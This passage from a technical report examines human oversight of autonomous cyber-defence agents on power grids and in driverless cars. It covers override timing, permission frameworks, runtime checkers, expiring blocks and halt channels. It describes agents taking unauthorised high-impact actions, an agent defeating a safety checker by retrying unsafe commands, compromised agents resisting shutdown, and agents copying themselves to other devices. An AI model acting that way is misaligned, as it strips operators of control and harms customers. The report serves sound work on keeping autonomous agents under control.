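The earlier cost model shows when a veto is worth the delay. Suppose the agent waits $W$ minutes, and $q$ is the chance that a person stops a needless action in that time. Waiting is better than acting at once if

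$$(1-p)\,q\,C > p\lambda W$$

With $p = 0.4$, $C = 100$, $\lambda = 10$ a minute and a wait of five minutes, $q$ has to exceed one third for the wait to be worthwhile, assuming the person never stops a justified response. If the person needs ten minutes to find out what the equipment is doing, $q$ is close to zero and the wait only helps the attacker.

The person who receives the alarm may not have all the information needed to approve a response. *The Blind Operator Trap* (2026), a contributed article in POWER Magazine, lists logins, network traffic, device behaviour and alerts among the data a chief information security officer may be able to see. The officer could use these to judge whether a connection looks hostile, but not whether a turbine can safely lose its controller. The control-room operator may know about the turbine but be unable to see the network, so a sound approval can require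 the two to talk by phone.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have studied drivers taking over from automated cars far more than people overruling defence agents. The driving experiments measure how quickly someone resumes driving. Resuming driving is easier than judging whether a control unit has malware, so the measured times give a rough lower limit on how long a driver would need to judge and override a security response.

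*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It measured the time from a takeover request, or from a visible hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, with individual condition averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry.

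Distraction delays a takeover most when it occupies the driver's hands. Holding a device added an average of 1.33 seconds, while looking at something without holding it added 0.29 seconds. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over. Many experiments repeat the takeover, so their averages probably understate how long a driver would take when facing a cyberattack for the first time.

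Averages also hide the slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues point out that published averages omit drivers who never reacted. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers without time pressure and found that those reading a newspaper took longer and their times varied more. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

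Experimenters often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take back control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed period suits everyone. In one experiment they list, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.79), and older drivers took 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84). If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which is common when a few values are much larger than the rest, about 5% of the young drivers and 8% of the older ones would need more than seven seconds. Those drivers faced little urgency, and some would have been faster in an emergency. But if an agent handed back 1,000 cars at once and 5% of the drivers were too slow, 50 cars would have no driver when the time ran out.

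Liang and colleagues suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In the experiments they compared, takeover took an average of 2.65 seconds, and the recommended periods left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of that. A car at 110 km/h travels about 264 metres in those 8.65 seconds, and a person or a system must steer it throughout. If the period is much longer, drivers may take the early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

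Studies disagree on whether drivers take over faster in urgent situations. Zhang and colleagues found that they do, whereas *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates urgent requests with takeover times 36.7% longer. The newer analysis also links fast takeovers to harder braking and steering and to moderately more crashes. Emergencies could cause both the fast takeovers and the crashes, so this link does not mean that drivers should respond slowly. However, a short takeover time is weak evidence that the takeover was safe.

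In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on the road by 364 drivers of cars with level 2 assistance. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, on average.

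The takeover did not necessarily cause the loss of margin, since a gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, these drivers had begun to act before the assistance switched off, so they had presumably seen the problem coming. Drivers might lose this advantage in a cyberattack, because nothing they see on the road would warn them that an agent was about to restart a control unit and cut off the assistance.

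Some drivers who do respond still cannot avoid the collision. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a crash. It also cites researchers who would have the car stop automatically in the hardest cases, without asking the driver to take over. Production cars may also alert drivers too late for them to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in which the takeover request came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

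Almost no driver could therefore meet the earlier deadline of 0.75 seconds for a forged steering command. An average driver would touch the brake within the 4.5 seconds that a forged acceleration command allows, but a slow one might not, and both would still need time to slow the car. Before switching off a suspect function, an agent should wait until the driver has control, unless the attacker is operating the function. In that case, the car needs a backup that works without the driver.

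### What remote staff can and cannot do

A driverless taxi has to rely on somebody elsewhere for help. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026), or one for every 43 of its 3,000 cars. They answer requests from the cars but do not watch them continuously. The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A question to a centre abroad and its reply therefore spend half a second in transit, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

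US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the remote staff who assist their autonomous vehicles and released the findings in March 2026, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey), gives average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the longest delay any company disclosed was 500 milliseconds. It cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Most of the companies' remote staff only advise the car, and nobody has established what delay is dangerous for advice, but Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

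Markey is pressing for federal rules, and his office reads the companies' answers critically. None of the seven companies disclosed how often their staff intervene, which is the report's most useful finding for a safety engineer. The companies said their cars would reject dangerous advice, but his office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. Remote staff can therefore also cause errors, and an attacker who reached the assistants' computers could exploit the way the cars act on advice.

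Network delay is small compared with the time a person needs to understand an unfamiliar scene. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites the view that one person cannot support a single vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time, because understanding each situation takes too much mental effort. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of ways to control cars remotely at road works, treats the number of vehicles one person can manage as an open question.

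The limit depends on the work as much as on the number of cars. If each of $N$ cars per assistant sends $r$ requests an hour and each request takes $m$ minutes, the assistant is busy for a share of the time equal to

$$u = \frac{N r m}{60}$$

With 43 cars and one-minute requests, $u$ reaches 1 at about 1.4 requests per car per hour, and above that rate the queue keeps growing. A suspected intrusion would take longer to examine than a confusing junction. If each request took ten minutes, the assistants could handle only one from each car about every seven hours.

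The Seat car that Häckel and colleagues monitored produced about 0.9 false alarms an hour. If 3,000 cars on the road raised alarms at that rate, 70 assistants would have about a minute and a half for each one, even if they did nothing else. This assumes the alarms are evenly spread, but the requests that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco arrived together. Remote approval can work only if alarms are rare and well filtered.

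### Alarm overload, over-reliance and routine approval

Control rooms have had too many alarms for decades. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Under a widely used industrial guideline, about one alarm every ten minutes is manageable in normal operation. The Milford Haven evidence comes from operators in a real emergency, although they ran a refinery rather than a grid. Grid operators in Ohio had the reverse problem in 2003, when their alarm system failed and the lack of alarms suggested that nothing was wrong.

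Security analysts face a steadier stream of alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. The practitioners attributed most false alarms to harmless activity that did match the detection rule. To tell this activity from an attack, an analyst has to know the organisation's ordinary business, such as who is travelling or which team is testing a server. At a utility, that would include the maintenance schedule. The study records the impressions of a small group, mostly about office networks, and does not measure a false-alarm rate.

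An automated adviser reduces people's workload but can also make them less watchful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, about two-thirds of the students followed it, even though they had learned in training that the instruments were always right. Trained grid operators might do better than students on an unfamiliar task, but an agent's mistakes would be harder for them to check against an instrument.

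An attacker can exploit an operator's habit of approving requests. In 2022, an intruder who had the password of a contractor for the ride-hailing company Uber tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. By Uber's account, the contractor at first ignored or refused the requests but eventually accepted one. An intruder at a utility might provoke a defence agent into proposing to isolate the same equipment every few minutes until a tired operator agrees. A single incident on an office network doesn't show how often this would work at a utility. Requiring a second person to decide after a set number of repeated requests would make it harder.

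Better explanations could help, within limits. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, reviews the problem for military networks. It too describes learned defence agents as opaque. The research it cites suggests that explanations work best when they relate to the operator's own decision, state how confident the agent is and arrive through the channels the team already uses. Too much explanation overloads people. The article is an expert assessment and reports no new experiment.

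None of these studies tested grid operators with a defence agent. Grid operators follow formal switching procedures and practise emergencies, which may make them more careful than an office worker responding to a login request. But a storm could bring them many ordinary alarms and the agent's requests in the same hour, and little research has tested how well they would judge the requests under those conditions.

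### Ukraine in 2015: restoring supply by hand

Falling back on human operators has worked in one well-documented attack on a distribution grid. On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at about 30 substations belonging to three Ukrainian companies and cut off roughly 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) reconstructs the attack. The intruders worked through the companies' own control systems, and in at least one control room, operators watched the cursor move across the screen but could not regain control.

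The attackers then erased data on control-room computers and overwrote the software of the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could no longer close the breakers remotely. They also flooded a call centre with calls, which kept customers from reporting the outage.

The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and supply returned within about six hours. The control systems took far longer to repair. A US government alert two months after the attack described all three companies as still running under constrained operations. They were delivering electricity again, but with much less remote control than before.

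Nobody overrode the attack while it was happening, but a slower intervention that did not depend on the damaged computers worked. It needed breakers that a person could close on site, crews who knew how to close them, and dispatchers who could coordinate the crews by telephone. No defence agent took part, but one that wrongly locked operators out of SCADA would leave a utility in a similar position. It would do less damage to the equipment if its software could still restore the old settings.

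More automated grids may be harder to restore by hand. Automation does not itself stop crews from operating breakers manually, and automatic switching can reconnect many customers within minutes. But a utility that rarely sends people to its substations has reason to employ fewer of them. The ten crews in the earlier example could visit 30 substations in six hours, but not 200. Crews also lose skills they never use. Some newer equipment has no practical manual mode, since nobody can visit tens of thousands of home solar inverters in an evening. The Ukrainian record shows that manual restoration was possible on one grid in 2015. A utility elsewhere could find out whether it is possible on its own grid only by switching off remote control at a few substations and timing its crews.

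### When the person in the loop is only nominal

Critics argue that human override often fails in practice because the operator has only seconds to decide, sees only the information the agent selects, and has approved many earlier requests without incident. They say such an operator delays the response, stops few mistakes and is blamed for the rest.

Operators who exercise no judgment are hard to detect because their decisions can still be right almost every time. If the agent asks for approval after every alarm from the earlier detector, of which 999 in 1,000 are false, an operator who refuses every request will be right 99.9% of the time but will block every response to a real attack. If a much better agent makes the right proposal 99% of the time, an operator who approves everything will be right 99% of the time but will prevent no wrongful outages.

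Dotterrer and colleagues write that in offensive operations, checking every action loses the advantage of autonomy, but "if verification is too infrequent, errors compound undetected". They want agents to flag low-confidence decisions for review, but they don't say how often people should check the rest. Defenders face the same trade-off, although their mistakes affect their own customers.

The objection is strong against approval at machine speed but much weaker for decisions that are slow, reversible or divisible into stages. The 11-day intrusion at the smaller Polish plant left time to phone the contractor and ask whether its engineers had connected to the controllers. A second opinion is most useful when the reviewer has information the agent lacks, such as the maintenance schedule or, as CERT Polska had, knowledge of what has happened at other sites.

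Reversible steps give that person time, and the earlier cost model already favours them. At 1 unit a minute, a needless block that an operator lifts after 15 minutes counts as 15 units, compared with 100 for a needless isolation. An agent could block the connection at once, ask before isolating the substation and ask again before reconnecting it. A separate approval for reconnection makes sense because reconnecting at the wrong time can do harm, and the operator can often take an extra ten minutes to decide.

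A driverless car could use the same sequence. It would pull over by itself, and remote staff would then decide whether to restart the driving computer.

A staged response, in which the agent takes a mild first step while a person decides what to do next, works only if that step slows the attacker. The AI agents in Booz Allen's test reached a control network in 16 minutes, so an operator who answered after 15 minutes would be reviewing a nearly complete attack unless the first step had slowed it. For a forged steering command, there is no mild first step to take while a person decides, so the car's designers have to decide beforehand what the car will do.

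## Designs that keep a wrong response from causing harm

Designers can restrict in advance what an agent can do, so that a mistake does limited damage even if nobody steps in. *SecODD*, by Kang, Yun and Choi, does this by defining a range within which the agent may act alone, much as an operational design domain does for a level 4 car.

### The SecODD framework

The range has four dimensions: the assets the agent may act on ($A$), the times at which it may act ($T$), the sensitivity of the data involved ($D$) and the responses it may use ($P$). The organisation that deploys the agent authorises a set of combinations:

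$$ODD_{sec} \subseteq A \times T \times D \times P$$

Permission therefore depends on the combination of action, target and circumstances, not on the action alone. In the worked example of an office network, the agent may slow traffic or isolate a single computer that is not in production use. It may not act alone during maintenance or software migrations, and it may never revoke a whole organisation's credentials at once. If it has no current information about planned changes, it may only give advice.

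The organisation can also define exceptions, such as temporarily allowing the agent to isolate a production computer when there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent integrity check. An attacker who can fake those signs could use the exception to widen the agent's powers.

The agent is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it proposes actions and a person decides whether to take them. In the reversible state, it acts alone, but only in ways that staff can undo within a set time. In the high-impact state, it may take serious actions that the organisation has authorised beforehand, and people must review them afterwards. In the halt state, it stops acting and loses nearly all its authority.

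Kang and colleagues also turn human override into a quantity that an auditor can check:

$$P_{int}(s,t) = \Pr(\text{a qualified person overrides within } \tau_O \mid s, t)$$

Here $s$ is the control state, $t$ the time and $\tau_O$ the time allowed. An organisation would estimate the probability from its records of how quickly staff respond and whether the override channel works. The probability can vary with time, so an average can be misleading. If operators respond in time to 95 of 100 test alarms, and all five misses come during storms, the average is 95% but the probability during a storm may be close to zero. Response records also show only that somebody acknowledged an alarm, not that the person understood it.

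The framework has four engineering requirements:

| Requirement | What the organisation must have | What an auditor measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | A record of every decision that the agent cannot rewrite, preferably sent over a one-way link | Share of the required evidence available after an incident |
| Human control | A display that lets a qualified person understand and override an action in time, with two approvals for the most serious actions | Time to override |
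| Rollback and recovery | A rehearsed rollback for reversible actions and a documented fallback for serious ones | Rehearsal success and recovery time |
| Safe halt | At least two independent channels for halting the agent | Whether both work and the agent's authority shrinks |

If a rollback rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act until it passes a new test.

Kang and colleagues apply these rules to two imagined failures. In the first, a critical server renames many files during an approved migration, and an agent mistakes this for ransomware. The agent shuts down a service for customers by isolating the server, ending users' sessions and freezing an account that the service needs. The action fails the audit because nobody had entered the migration in the list of permitted times, though it passes the checks on logs, override time and rollback. Kang and colleagues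 propose limiting the agent to advice when information about planned changes is missing, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware.

The second failure begins when maintenance leaves a clock slightly wrong. One-time passwords depend on accurate clocks, so many legitimate logins fail, and the agent concludes that somebody is trying stolen passwords. It revokes credentials across the organisation and contacts a person only afterwards, which fails on both permission and human control. Kang and colleagues would remove the agent's power to revoke credentials en masse and have it slow down logins or ask for extra proof of identity instead.

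Kang and colleagues assigned the passes and failures by applying their rules to assumed facts, without measuring a working system, and both cases concern security centres, not grids or cars. The first case also shows that an audit result can look better than the outcome, because the agent's action passed three of the four checks even though customers lost the service. On a grid, people would already have lost supply by the time the rollback began.

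### Permissions for a substation and a car

The two tables apply the same idea to physical equipment. They are based on which messages a response interrupts rather than how sensitive the data is, because a delayed trip message is more dangerous than a leaked one. The entries and times are illustrative. The agent may take only the actions listed in its table.

**Substation**

| Equipment | When | Messages affected | Response | Authority |
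|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Always | None, because the agent reads copies | Keep more detailed logs | Agent alone |
| Contractor's remote login | The maintenance schedule is current and shows no work | Logins and file transfers | Block for 15 minutes | Agent alone |
| Engineering workstation | No switching or repair is under way | Changes to relay settings | Hold the changes for 15 minutes | Agent alone |
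| Link to the control room | Local control works and no storm is expected | Measurements and operators' commands | Isolate the site | Two people |
| Relays and breakers | Never | Trip messages | Restart, block or change settings | Forbidden |

**Driverless car**

| Equipment | When | Messages affected | Response | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Always | None, because the agent reads copies | Keep more detailed logs | Agent alone |
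| Entertainment system | No driving function depends on it | Apps, music and phone data | Cut it off for 10 minutes | Agent alone |
| Mobile connection | The car can finish its trip offline | Remote commands and updates | Block for one minute | Agent alone |
| Front camera | Radar and a second camera agree | Images | Ignore the camera and slow down gently | Agent alone |
| Driving computer | The car has parked | All driving commands | Restart | Remote staff |
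| Steering and brakes | Never while moving | Steering and braking commands | Restart or isolate | Forbidden |

Such a list prevents the agent from restarting the brakes at speed, however high its confidence in a detection. The gateway or firewall has to enforce the list, since a faulty agent might ignore one in its own software. A permitted action can still do harm in circumstances the designers did not foresee. Small actions can also add up. Blocking one contractor does little harm, but blocking every contractor in a region after a storm would delay repairs everywhere, so there should be a regional cap on blocked connections as well as on disconnected power.

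*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar catalogue for industrial sites, in which every action has a maximum duration, an approval rule and a rollback procedure. Each entry would also have to name the protocol and devices involved, so "block suspicious traffic" would be too vague to include.

Ghanem simulated 1,000 attacks on a factory with 74 devices. The attacker reached the physical process in 24.7% of cases when the factory used its existing fixed defences, and in 3.3% when an agent adjusted logging, login checks, decoys and the checking of commands. The agent could not alter safety logic or block critical traffic without approval, so limited powers may be enough to stop many attacks. But every defence in the comparison had the same restrictions, so the test does not show how much the restrictions reduced protection.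 The agent also took an average of 90 simulated minutes to contain an attack, while the AI models in Booz Allen's test reached a control network in about 16 minutes.

### Protection that the agent cannot reach

The safety functions in Ghanem's factory are hardwired and outside the agent's control. In a substation, a relay with its own wire to the breaker can clear a short circuit even if the agent has blocked the whole network. A separate thermostat could have switched off NASA's oven after the restart.

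This separation keeps a wrong response from disabling the last line of protection, but the response can still trigger that protection. The Hatch reactor's safety system worked, but the plant still lost 48 hours of production. Separation is also incomplete where relays send trip messages over a network that the agent can block.

### Blocks that expire and changes that staff can undo

A firewall can lift a block automatically after a set time unless the agent renews it. Without this time limit, an agent that crashes after blocking a connection leaves the block in place until somebody notices. If a needless block does the same harm every minute, one that lasts from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, does 240 times as much harm as one that expires after 15 minutes. The timer has to run in the firewall, because a timer in the agent would stop when the agent crashed.

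*Nexus* (2026) tested this mechanism on ordinary routes in a network for AI agents, not on security blocks. Routes with a five-second limit stayed available when the software renewed them every two seconds, and disappeared after 5.0 to 5.3 seconds when it did not. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds a rule for agents that delegate work, which is that a permission one agent passes to another can never last longer than the original.

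Expiry offers no protection if a mistaken agent keeps renewing the block, so a person should have to approve renewals after the first few. An intruder can also wait for the block to end, and a temporary measure may come with a lasting one. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a response system for small connected devices disconnects a suspicious device and revokes its certificate without operator approval. Staff can easily reverse the disconnection, but the device still cannot log in without a valid certificate. At a substation, the revocation would remain in effect after a timed disconnection ended.

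Rollback undoes changes that do not expire by themselves, such as new firewall rules. Showing that it works reliably takes many rehearsals. Twenty successes in a row give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%, and showing that it is below 5% takes 59 in a row. The rehearsals should include a machine that cannot receive instructions over the network, like the computers in the CrowdStrike outage. Ghanem's system checks that rollback is feasible before it allows an action.

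Rollback can also restore the password or software flaw that let the intruder in, so staff have to close that route before they restore the old configuration.

### Trial operation without authority

Before letting an agent act, a utility can run it on live data and record what it would have done. Ghanem recommends starting this way, with operators accepting or rejecting each proposal, and then automating only passive, reversible steps such as extra logging.

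A trial measures needless responses much better than missed attacks. At the utility in the base-rate example, 100 days would produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real attack. Engineers could estimate quite precisely how often the agent would have blocked harmless traffic, but they would learn almost nothing about how many attacks it misses. They also wouldn't learn how its responses affect equipment, because the agent doesn't carry them out during the trial.

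Trial results apply only to the version that the utility tested, so a new version needs a new trial, even if the update is urgent. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent for security centres that records which version made each decision and lets staff change one setting to replace a version that performs badly.

### A checker that can replace a command

Once an agent has authority to act, an independent checker can inspect each command before it takes effect. Engineers call this runtime assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, Simplex, in which a learned controller runs the equipment while a monitor watches it. When the monitor detects danger, a switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller.

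Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested such a checker on simulated grids with no cyberattack. It calculates what each proposed command would do one step ahead and rejects the command if

$$\max_{\ell}\, \rho_\ell > 1$$

where $\rho_\ell$ is the load on line $\ell$ as a share of its limit. It then looks for a safe command that changes as little of the proposal as possible. On a small grid, the learned controller kept the system running for an average of 188 steps out of 200 with the checker and 164 without it. Random commands with a safety check lasted only 102 steps, so a checker cannot make up for a poor controller.

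Malik's checker would let a defence agent cut a substation's link to the control room, a common mistake, because doing so overloads no line in the next step. A checker for defence agents would also have to test whether operators can still see and control the equipment. It also needs a safe substitute for a rejected command, which is harder to find for a defence agent than for an ordinary controller. Ghanem's system falls back on changing nothing or monitoring more closely, which is safe if the alarm is false but lets a real attack continue.

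An agent can also wear down a checker by trying again. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a checker that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe commands. If an agent proposes $k$ unsafe commands and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. The agent need not be malicious, since many planners simply try something else after a rejection. The remedy is to have the checker work out a whole set of safe commands and control the chance that any unsafe command is in it. The agent must also have no other route to the equipment.

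Wan and colleagues prove a second limit that no improvement to the checker can remove. Suppose two situations require different decisions but produce similar data. Then

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \geq 1$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of approving an unsafe command, $\beta$ is the chance of failing to allow a useful one, and $\delta$ measures how well the data distinguish the situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Take an engineer and an intruder who use the same laptop and password, with $\delta = 0.1$. If the checker may wrongly approve an isolation only 5% of the time, it must also fail to allow a justified one at least 85% of the time. Only more data would help, and a phone call to the engineer may be the quickest way to get it.

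*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a paper on mobile robots, points out two practical drawbacks. Filters that adjust commands continuously can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. Simplex avoids such filters, but it allows the learned controller to operate only where engineers have certified that the backup can recover.

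### Halting an agent that is itself faulty or compromised

An attacker who takes over a defence agent gains its permissions and its view of the network. Operators then have to stop the agent without relying on it to follow commands. SecODD therefore includes two independent halt channels. One could be a command over the management network that cancels the agent's credentials, and the other a physical switch that disconnects the agent from the firewall it controls.

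If each shutdown channel fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if both run over the same network, one fault or intruder can block them together. SecODD does not specify whether one channel should be enough to switch the agent off. It should be, because if both were required, an attacker could keep the agent running by blocking one. However, accepting either channel gives an attacker two ways to switch the defence off.

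Halting the agent does not undo what it has already done. A compromised agent may have blocked operators at several sites, but blocks that expire unless the agent renews them will end after the halt. The logs must already be stored beyond the agent's reach, or the attacker can erase the evidence of what it changed. Restoring an earlier version of the agent helps if an update was bad, but not if the attacker controls the computer it runs on. If agents can copy themselves to neighbouring devices, as in the AICA timeline, the halt must reach every copy. The original intruder may still be active, so the halted system also needs fixed defences that work without the agent.

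### Safe states for a grid

The mildest fallback for a substation is local control, in which relays and voltage regulators keep running on their stored settings without the control room. Those settings become less suitable as demand changes. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright, Lampe and Rawson, 2025) advises utilities to plan and practise such reduced modes, including one for when staff do not trust the data on their screens.

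The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber-security agency, describes how a fictitious transmission company isolates its OT in stages. The company first blocks remote access to OT by remote workers, then from its own offices. Next it cuts all links between office systems and OT, then less important links to other OT networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, an Australian official calls full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience". An agent could reasonably block remote workers on its own, since staff can reverse that step quickly.

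The agency recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because partial tests can miss shared dependencies such as clocks, login services and network addresses. An agent that isolated a site without such a test could stop equipment that nobody knew depended on the office network. Systems that stay isolated also miss security updates, and staff carry files in on removable drives that may hold malware.

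Controlled islanding goes further and changes the flow of power. Operators or automatic equipment open selected breakers to split the grid into parts that can each balance supply and demand. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes islanding as a last resort against collapse and divides the problem into when and where to split the grid. Timing matters because splitting too early cuts connections that were still supporting the grid, and splitting too late leaves the disturbance in every part.

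Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, let learned agents decide when to island, or disconnect, four simulated microgrids. When an agent's islanding signal passes a threshold, its microgrid disconnects for at least four time steps, which prevents rapid switching, and sheds demand that it cannot supply. In the larger test, 77.8% of 4,649 islandings coincided with an attack, and about 1,030 did not.

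That share is less impressive than it sounds because attacks were very common in the simulation. During training, a new attack began with a probability of 45% at each step when none was under way. If we assume for illustration that each attack lasted four steps, attacks would fill about 77% of the time, and an agent that disconnected at random would do almost as well. On a real grid, where attacks are rare, most islandings by the same agent would probably be needless. The effects on neighbouring microgrids were more encouraging. They disconnected at the same time in 20.3% of cases, and their lowest voltage was 94.3% of nominal, just above the 94% minimum.

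Islanding can also make a disturbance worse. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) modelled the currents that solar storms drive through power lines and found that, in some scenarios, islanding redirected these currents and raised the estimated losses. An attacker may also want to cause islanding. *Impact Assessment of Cyberattacks in Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2025) describes an intruder who waits for a fault and then opens the breaker that connects a microgrid to the main grid. An agent with authority over that breaker gives the intruder another way to open it.

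Workers can still run equipment by hand when the software cannot be trusted. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) recommends a hand-off-auto mode, which lets a worker at the equipment take over from the controller, and regular practice in using it. Water Online (2025) reports that a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, kept serving its customers by hand after a cyberattack, and describes this as a temporary advantage of old analogue equipment. US advice quoted by Cybersecurity Dive therefore includes practising the switch to manual operation in case isolation fails.

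### Safe states for a vehicle

Reducing speed is usually the best first step for a car because it makes most later failures less dangerous. Braking gently to a stop at 2 m/s² takes about 15 seconds and 233 metres from 110 km/h, and about 7 seconds and 48 metres from 50 km/h. An agent that suspects that the driving computer is compromised can therefore slow the car before isolating anything, provided that the intruder does not already control the speed. Slowing can also be dangerous on a motorway, where a car at 50 km/h may surprise the drivers behind it.

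A driverless car can carry two steering channels and two braking channels, with separate power supplies, so that it can keep steering and braking until it stops even if one channel fails. If each steering channel fails on one trip in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 100 million. A malicious update that works on both channels removes this advantage. The backup should therefore run different software and not accept updates at the same time as the main channel. The agent's permissions should also let it isolate one channel only if the other has just passed a check.

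A car takes longer to reach a good stopping place than to stop where it is. If the next exit is 2 kilometres away, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs its steering, brakes and sensors to keep working for two minutes to reach it. The car should store the location of a suitable stopping place and a route to it on a backup computer, and update both as it drives, so that it doesn't need the cloud when something goes wrong.

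A runtime checker may not preserve the option to stop safely. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing checkers focus on local dangers such as collisions and road edges. Its framework instead tests whether a command leaves the rest of the trip possible. The same distinction applies to stopping. Each metre of a drive into a long tunnel may be safe, but if a car is expected to lose its driving computer, it should stop before the entrance.

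### Physical limits and the objection to more layers

Any safeguard that runs as software can fail if an attacker alters that software. In cyber-informed engineering, developed at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, engineers start from the physical harm that must not happen and look for a design that prevents it whatever the computers do. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* sets out the principles and the questions engineers should ask at each stage of a system's life. The laboratory prefers eliminating a hazard, substituting something safer or building in a control to relying on written procedures, which it rates as cheaper but less effective.

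Lampe and Gold describe three kinds of engineered control. Direct replacement swaps a digital function for a physical one. Redundancy puts a physical mechanism alongside the digital one. A boundary mechanism enforces a limit the software cannot exceed, as a relief valve does for pressure. On a grid, a mechanical stop can keep a voltage regulator from moving outside its safe range, whether the wrong command comes from an intruder or the agent.

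In a car, a hardware limit on the steering motor would slow the effect of a forged command. Reducing the car's sideways acceleration from 3 to 1 m/s² would delay the lane crossing in the earlier example from 0.75 to 1.3 seconds. But the limit would also slow genuine commands. Moving 2 metres sideways to avoid a pedestrian would take 2 seconds instead of about 1.2, so the engineers have to decide which danger is greater at each speed.

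Critics object that every added layer brings its own faults, much as conflicting sensors stopped the turbine at Little Barford. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers may exploit network automation software. SecODD recommends one-way links for its logs, but the directorate warns that a badly installed one can disrupt operations by dropping the replies that some systems expect.

The objection is a good reason to count a safeguard's own failures. Suppose an agent wrongly isolates a site once every ten years and a checker prevents 90% of these errors. The checker then prevents 0.09 wrongful isolations a year, or about one every 11 years. If it causes equally serious disruptions more often than that, the site would be better off without it. Few tests of checkers report the numbers needed for this comparison.

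Some safeguards prevent harm by removing a capability. Lampe and Gold suggest choosing a motor drive whose settings an engineer changes with small switches on the device, so an intruder would have to be in the room to change them. Similarly, an agent without a password for the relays needs no checker to stop it from changing their settings. An intruder could still steal the password from an engineer.

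## Surveys and expert assessments of how much autonomy is in use

As of late 2026, industrial operators mainly use AI in security to spot suspicious activity and help analysts, and few let it act on its own. The most detailed figures come from a survey by Takepoint Research, an industrial cybersecurity analyst firm. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a press release from one of the survey's sponsors, reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security. Only 5.0% had "agentic" AI in production, and another 16.2% had it in a pilot or proof of concept.

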